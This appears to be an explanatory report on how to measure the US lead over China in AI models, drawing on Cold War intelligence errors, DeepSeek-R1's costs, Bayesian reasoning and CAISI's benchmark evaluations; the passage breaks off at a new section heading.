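# Estimating National Leads in AI and How Fast They Erode

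## What a national lead in AI is and why its size matters

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country is ahead of another in the technology. Analysts usually state it in months or as a percentage difference in test scores. Nearly all estimates compare the United States with China. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, US developers built every model at the frontier (the best performance any model had reached by a given date) from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind. European firms are further back. CEPA, a Washington think tank, rates France's Mistral as mid-tier at best.

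Estimates of the US lead in AI have shrunk quickly. Around the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people spoke of a lead of months.

### Models, compute, benchmarks and weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means running examples through it and adjusting the weights a little each time so that the output comes closer to what the developer wants. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released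 in March 2023, and about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek's R1, which came out 22 months later and was much stronger. Methods improve, so a later developer can often reach a given level of performance with less compute. Running a finished model for its users also takes compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In PortBench, which a US government body built, the model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Developers publish benchmark scores with most releases, but they choose which scores to publish, and a model may have been trained on a public benchmark's questions. Evaluators therefore also use held-out benchmarks, whose questions were not public.

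Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Others keep the weights private and sell access to these closed models through an app or a programming interface, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model if necessary. Epoch AI found that the gap between the countries closely resembled the gap between closed and open models, because through 2025 nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the US frontier models were closed. This resemblance may not last. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, a leading US developer, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary.

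### Who builds the models and who measures them

The main US developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM; and the technology group Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Their rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis shortly after its release in July 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because four US companies had released newer models.

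Developers have an interest in how their models compare, and much of the useful evidence comes from three outside evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST says CAISI's work includes assessing the capabilities of US and adversary systems and the state of international competition. CAISI is independent of the companies, but it has a stake in the competition between countries, since NIST also describes it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattack. CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 together, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release. The third evaluator, Epoch AI, is not a government body. It publishes the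 Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale.

### Three things that "ahead" can mean

The simplest meaning of a national lead in AI is that a country has the best model. Most published estimates measure this kind of lead, because anyone with access to two models can test them side by side.

A country can also be ahead in the chips, skilled people, energy and money needed to build the next model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) separated this kind of lead from the quality of today's models. It predicted that China would probably match US model capabilities during 2025, but argued that the United States would keep its real advantage, a much larger total stock of computing power. On Epoch AI's scale, China had not matched the United States by the end of that year. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith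 (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. China has the advantage in energy, which an expert quoted by TIME calls the key input on which the United States is least competitive.

Finally, a country can lead in using AI, meaning that its factories, hospitals, ministries or armed forces do more with it than those of other countries, whoever built the models. China's "AI Plus" programme has this aim, and Brookings describes it as a plan to work AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Anthropic considers model capability the most important front, but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. Ukraine, the extreme case, has no frontier developer, yet CEPA calls it the world's fastest adopter of battlefield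 AI and reports that autonomous navigation raised drone strike success from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

These leads don't necessarily change together. One release can close a gap between models overnight, but a chip industry takes many years to build. A claim that a country is "ahead in AI" is therefore hard to check unless the speaker says which lead they mean.

### Capability gap, lag and forward gap

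For models, three measures are in use, and three scores from Epoch AI's data are enough to show how they differ.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 24 September 2025 | 145.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 |

At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model, and Qwen3-Max had the highest score of any Chinese model. The **capability gap** between two models is the difference between their scores on the same scale on the same date. For these two models, it was 8.7 points.

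The **lag** is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. o3 was the first US model to pass 145.3 points, in mid-April, so on 31 December China's lag was eight and a half months. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops at once, so an estimate from the week after a big Chinese release will nearly always be smaller than one from the week before.

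The **forward gap** is the time between when the leader reaches a level and when a forecaster expects the follower to reach it. Someone who expected a Chinese model to score 154 in November 2026 would put the forward gap at twelve months. This is longer than the lag because the forecaster expects the follower to make the same progress more slowly than the leader did. The forward gap has to be forecast, but the forecast can be checked once the follower reaches the level. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to surpass it came out in May 2024, fourteen months later.

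The same gap in points represents less time when the frontier moves faster. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points and four months, according to Epoch AI. In the example above, a slightly larger gap corresponded to more than eight months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, which is wider than the gap itself.

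### Which country a model belongs to

Epoch AI assigns a model to the country of the organisation that developed it. This is usually straightforward, but Google DeepMind has an American parent and a London headquarters. Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and counts its models towards the US frontier. If Epoch AI had credited Gemini 3 Pro to Britain alone, Britain would have led the world at the end of 2025, and the US margin over China would have been just under 7 points instead of 8.7. The lag would have been the same, because it depends on the date of o3, an OpenAI model.

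A model's inputs may also come from outside its developer's country. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, at least for the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. And because anyone may modify an open-weight model, a company in a third country can take Chinese weights, train them further and release the result under its own name. A table sorted by developer would attribute all of that model's ability to the third country.

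tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose splitting Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. Nobody can read that split off a benchmark. Whether it matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. A hospital under cyberattack has no reason to care where the attacker's model got its abilities, but an official who wants to know what China could build if those routes were closed needs little else.

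### The decisions that turn on the estimate

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and the size of the lead is often cited in the debate over these controls. Feith credits the controls with a significant part of China's growing chip shortfall. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. Some observers worry that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. A short lag could mean either that the controls do not work or that they would work if the government closed the loopholes. According to Chow, Washington also faces choices about how tightly to guard access to US frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad.

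The lead also affects whether the leading country can slow down to work on safety without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so probably an agreement with China.

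The lag between closed and open-weight models gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new ability to find and exploit software flaws, its developer can limit who uses it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers have it too, permanently and without safeguards. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and by its account the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders have to do this kind of work before open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in offensive cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model performed about as well on a set of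 simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months measured to the model's release, or five measured to the release of its weights, which is the date that matters to defenders.

### How far apart the estimates are

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (1 May 2026) put the model, the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some tests that were not public, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

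In July, days after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

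Estimates in percentages make the gap sound even smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the difference in performance in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", although Caixin Global (2026) had reported a smaller gap of 2.7 percent in April. A 3 percent difference in scores can also be consistent with a lag of eight months, because half a year of progress may add only a few points on a test that the best models have nearly mastered.

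## What a single demonstration shows

Opinions about a national lead often change after one striking event, such as a flypast of new bombers, a rocket launch or the release of an unexpectedly good AI model. Such an event proves that the country could achieve the result at least once, under conditions it chose. This sets a lower bound on the country's ability, which may be much greater. The event alone doesn't show how often the country could repeat the result, how many attempts failed beforehand, what the success cost or how soon the next step will follow.

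During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies had to estimate Soviet strength from a few visible events. The government has since declassified many of their estimates, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union actually had.

### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new heavy bomber, the M-4 Bison, at the Aviation Day display in Moscow. The Bison seemed almost as capable as the American B-52. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history by the US Central Intelligence Agency, the same ten aircraft apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts knew that an air force can never fly all its aircraft at once, so they assumed a total of up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons, gives a different account, in which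 ten bombers of two types passed the stand six times.

Analysts made the larger error when they then forecast how many bombers the Soviet Union would build. In 1954, before the display, they had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers for in-flight refuelling.

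In an estimate of March 1956, the analysts called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and said they had also relied on their judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They expected those leaders to put great effort into long-range bombers. But the Soviet leadership was never satisfied with the Bison bomber, and by the late 1950s it had decided to concentrate on missiles.

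CIA analysts corrected the estimate by studying production at Soviet aircraft factories, partly with information from U-2 spy plane flights. By 1958 they had lowered the projections to roughly the real numbers.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American public, but Keeley writes in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that US intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite in orbit by the end of 1957. President Eisenhower said the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air". Anyone who had read the intelligence forecasts had little reason to change their mind when Sputnik was launched.

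The intelligence agencies changed their forecasts anyway. Until March 1957 they had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly accurate. After Sputnik they changed the date to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they forecast up to 500 deployed missiles by mid-1961, when the actual number was four. As with the bombers, the forecast made before the demonstration was more accurate.

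The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) recounts that a CIA paper repeated the claim as fact that June. In February 1960 the agencies jointly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers, and the Air Force added its own higher figures for the later years.

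| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some evidence already suggested that these numbers were too high. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody could find any trace of either. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, which was hard to disprove while U-2 flights had yet to cover large parts of the country.

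Satellite photographs settled the dispute. In August 1960 a US satellite returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union, and a mission in December photographed an ICBM site. By the summer of 1961 analysts had identified several launch complexes and found that many suspected sites had none. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies' new estimate that September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, although the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and this time the actual number, 91, was within the range.

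The Soviet Union had demonstrated a real ability, since its first ICBM, the SS-6, was a reliable rocket and remained the main launcher of the Soviet space programme. But the SS-6 was an awkward weapon. Its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better model. Observers could not have worked out from the launch of a satellite that the rocket was ill-suited to be a weapon or that so few would be deployed.

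### The Soviet atomic bomb

US analysts made the opposite error in the 1940s, when they had no Soviet demonstration to go on. In October 1946, the intelligence office that later became part of the CIA predicted a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that by July 1948 the analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and that they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. Five days later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb, ending a four-year US monopoly.

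Further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and did not know that Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals. They also based their timetable on the American project. But the Soviet scientists had help from espionage, captured German specialists and published American information, and they knew from the start that a bomb would work.

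One piece of evidence supported the right conclusion. From late 1946 a chemical engineer reported on a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that was producing very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts saw that that much uranium implied two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union lacked the ore to supply them.

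A US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 picked up the first signs of the Soviet test. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a "few months", but not everyone there accepted this defence, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He was right about the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had thought most probable was almost four years too late. The Soviet Union had demonstrated nothing before the test, but this had told analysts very little about its progress, because a secret programme can come close to success without any public event.

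### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1. The company started with its existing model, V3, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program checked whether the final answers were right, and training strengthened the reasoning that had led to correct ones. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, an experimental version's score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, and the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent.

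R1 was a much better demonstration than a flypast because DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone could run it as often as they liked and look for its failures. By the time the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. The paper also says that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, sometimes mixed languages, and spent too long on easy questions.

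Much of the excitement was about the cost, which outsiders could not test in the same way. People widely quoted a figure of about $6 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which had appeared in December, and it refers to V3. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

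The figure covers only the final training of V3. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes researchers' salaries, because it is based on a price per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The costs DeepSeek left out of its $6 million figure were probably large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers use most of their computing power on experiments, and that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek is similar, the whole project cost several times the published figure. Many people nevertheless compared the $6 million with US companies' spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost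 "much more" than $100 million, but OpenAI has never published a breakdown, so the two numbers may not cover the same things.

The figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from standard formulas that a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but the usual relationship between a model's size, its training data and the computing power it needs still held.

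After DeepSeek released R1, investors sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten companies such as Nvidia, as CTV News recalled in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

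Part of that reading was correct. People who thought China was years behind were wrong, and R1 was good evidence of that. R1 also changed what other companies did. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released an open-weight model.

Later evidence gives less support to the idea that China had caught up or was about to. More than a year after R1, CAISI still put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. R1 also did not show that computing power had stopped mattering. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, but it considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. It expects that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot make up the whole difference through efficiency. R1 also came out at an unusual time, when several companies were all working out reasoning, a new method that gave a much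 bigger boost than most innovations do. A developer that catches up at such a time may not be able to do so again with the next model.

The comparison to Sputnik was more apt than the people who made it probably intended. In both cases, the achievement was real, some of the key information was available beforehand, and people drew conclusions about things they had not seen.

### How far one demonstration should move an estimate

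Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a demonstration should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a country is more than six months behind, which is a probability of 80 percent. The country then demonstrates an impressive model. The analyst judges that it had a 30 percent chance of managing this if it is more than six months behind, and a 60 percent chance if it is not. The demonstration is twice as likely if the country is close, so the odds that it is far behind fall by half:

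4 × (30% ÷ 60%) = 2

The new odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. The analyst should still think the country is probably more than six months behind, but with less confidence.

The two percentages are judgments, and they depend on the question. A country with four missiles can launch a satellite about as easily as a country with 500. A launch is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, and it should barely change the odds that the country has a large missile force.

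A second demonstration of the same strength would bring the odds down to 1 to 1, but only if it were independent of the first. A hundred articles about R1 count as one demonstration because they all describe the same model. The observers at the 1955 air display treated a repeat as new evidence when they counted the same ten bombers twice.

The evidence is weaker still if the country announces only its successes. Suppose it tries in several fields, with the same chance of success in each. The analyst sees one impressive model and does not know how many attempts there were. With enough attempts, even a country that is far behind will nearly always produce an impressive model.

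| Fields tried | Chance of at least one success if far behind | Chance if not | Odds that it is far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 51% | 84% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 97% | almost 100% | 3.9 to 1 |

With ten attempts, the demonstration provides almost no evidence, and the odds are nearly back at 4 to 1. If the analyst could also see the failures, they might learn a lot. For example, one success in five known attempts would raise the odds that the country is far behind to about 19 to 1, because a country that was close would usually have succeeded more often.

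The Soviet Union hid its failures. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at the test range, and secret sources later told the CIA that hundreds of officials and staff had been killed or injured. The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion, and Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had died in an air crash. The CIA could detect tests that failed after launch, about 20 percent of them, but its director told the Senate that it did not know how many had failed before launch.

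AI developers rarely publish their failed training runs or worst benchmark scores. The best way to guard against this bias is to look for results the developer did not select, such as CAISI's results for V4 Pro.

### Who gains from a large or a small gap

People who interpret a rival's demonstration often have a stake in the answer, which is a good reason to check their estimates but does not make them wrong. In the August 1960 US estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. Parkinson and Potter observe that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. Air Force generals used the threat to challenge Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from influential senators, including John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. The Army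 and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so a low number suited them, but their number was also the closest to the truth.

Honest analysts can also exaggerate out of caution. Garthoff explains that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying more protection than necessary. That may be a sensible way to plan, but readers need to know whether an estimate is a worst case or a forecast. Analysts also tended to forget that the Soviet Union might respond to whatever the United States built, so preparing for an exaggerated threat could help to create a real one.

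Officials also have reasons to play down a rival. Eisenhower wanted to keep the public calm, and the CIA's director had his agency's reputation to protect after the 1949 test. Analysts' estimates did not become more accurate after the missile gap. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, in the following decade they underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them before.

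A rival's motives can also change. The Soviet Union kept its atomic programme secret in the 1940s, when it was further ahead than the Americans thought, but in the late 1950s it boasted about its missiles even though it had hardly any.

In both the US and China, some people benefit from saying that the American lead in AI is large, and others from saying that it is small. An American company that wants less regulation or more public money can point to a Chinese rival close behind, while one looking for investors may prefer to say its lead is safe. Officials who defend the export controls can cite a large lead as proof that the controls work. A Chinese developer usually wants customers to believe it has caught up, but if it is short of chips, it may also want its government to know how far behind it is. When Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap between US and Chinese AI might be widening,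 he was talking down his own side, which makes the remark more credible than a boast. However, his company could benefit from more help with computing power, which makes the remark weaker evidence.

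## Choosing and reading benchmarks

A benchmark lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but a model that trails its rivals by a few points on one test may trail by 30 on another, so whoever picks the tests has a lot of influence over the estimated lead. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of two months, but CAISI's May 2026 evaluation used a different set of tests and found it level with GPT-5, a lag of eight months.

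### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It committed itself to the list in advance, so it could not drop a test because V4 did well on it. Two of the nine were held-out tests. One was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. NIST published these scores:

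| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
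| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

On six of the tests, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points. On the other three (CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it trailed by an average of 35 points. DeepSeek's report included none of those three. DeepSeek could hardly have included PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, but readers of the report still couldn't see how far V4 trailed on these tests.

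The three difficult tests also decided the overall result. In December 2025, CAISI had tested GPT-5 on four of the nine benchmarks as part of its evaluation of another Chinese model. V4 beat GPT-5's earlier scores on all four, by 3 to 11 points. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its set-up in between, but V4 must have done worse on other tests to come out level with GPT-5 overall. CAISI gave each domain equal weight when it combined the scores, so the three mathematics tests together counted for no more than abstract reasoning, for which it listed only ARC-AGI-2. A simple average of the nine scores would have given mathematics three times as much weight as abstract reasoning, and V4 would have looked better.

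### Tests near their ceiling

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is a single problem. All three of CAISI's mathematics tests use problems for advanced high school students, and in 2026 they no longer show which country's models are better at mathematics.

Gaps in percentage points also look smaller than they are when scores are close to 100%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 90%, so V4 trailed by six points but made two and a half times as many mistakes. The odds of a right answer were 24 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 9 to 1 for V4, a ratio of 2.7. On PortBench the ratio was about 4.5, less than twice as large, although the gap in points was almost six times as large.

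In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the gap between American and Chinese models depended even more on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 89.8%. DeepSeek's R1, by then almost a year old, scored 87.5%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Kimi 40.0% and R1 16.7%. Someone who looked only at MMLU-Pro would have concluded that China had been level with the United States all year.

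Faulty questions can keep a model that answers everything correctly from scoring 100%, because the answer key marks some correct answers wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks. But the chart behind that number appears to cover only 50 questions that a statistical method had already flagged as suspicious, so the error rate for the whole test would be much lower.

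Small tests have wide margins of error even when the scores are far from the ceiling. NIST gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider interval than other models' because that score was based on one benchmark with 41 tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives V4's PortBench score a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, so a gap of 34 points is far too large to be noise.

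### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI is an interested party. It is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation as a national victory. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

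However, CAISI has also published results that Lutnick would probably not have chosen. In September 2025 it found that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek had gained the cost advantage. It ran DeepSeek's V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it had set the model up correctly. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is also close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, when the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

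The private tests are harder to defend because outsiders cannot inspect them. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so readers cannot tell whether its choice of programs and languages suits American models. The ARC-AGI-2 result eases this concern, since a separate foundation wrote those puzzles and the gap was almost the same size. Private tests may also be less secret from developers of closed models. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions, but it has to send questions to closed models through a cloud service. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that a few third parties may have seen its semi-private puzzles, though there is no evidence that any US developer trained on them.

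The cost comparison depends on which US model CAISI chose. CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (a word or piece of a word), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A comparison with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which DeepSeek regards as V4's equals, would probably have made V4 look much cheaper, since CAISI excluded both for their higher prices. CAISI's choice is still reasonable if its capability scores are right, because GPT-5.4 mini's overall score (749) is much closer to V4's (800) than Opus 4.6's (999) is. A reader who trusts DeepSeek's benchmarks more than CAISI's will dispute CAISI's cost comparison as well as its estimate of the lag.

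CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, and it left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. So the comparison covers the work V4 is good at and excludes the cost of failed attempts.

### Training on the questions

If a model has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination, its score partly measures memory.

The usual sign of contamination is a high score on a well-known test and a low score on a private test of the same skill. V4 fits this pattern, with 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, where the model fixes reported problems in well-known open-source software, and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell from 73% to 41%, slightly more than V4, so PortBench may be harder for weaker models regardless of where they come from. V4's largest gap was on CTF-Archive, whose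 questions are public. V4's drop on PortBench is therefore consistent with contamination, but it would probably be about as large without it.

Annual exams offer a cleaner check, because a model trained before an exam was written cannot have memorised it. Artificial Analysis scored 19 models on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, the school mathematics competition. The seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score on the 2025 exam, and the twelve Western models lost 10%. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the new exam was not harder for people.

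This is weak evidence that Chinese models handle new questions less well. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The models within each group also varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B lost only 2%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 15 points to 6, a loss of 60%.

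The same calculation with two other testers' scores gave much smaller differences:

| Source of the scores | Average loss, Chinese models | Average loss, Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10% |
| GAIR, a research group | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vals AI, a testing company | 11.2% | 10.8% |

GAIR and Vals AI included more weak models, whose scores are noisy, so their results do not refute the first result. Close copies of some 2025 questions were online before the exam, which may have hidden part of the effect. The three comparisons do not settle whether Chinese models in 2025 had a general problem with new questions. Even a clear difference would not have shown that anyone trained on the answers, because a model can generalise badly for other reasons.

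### Tuning for well-known tests

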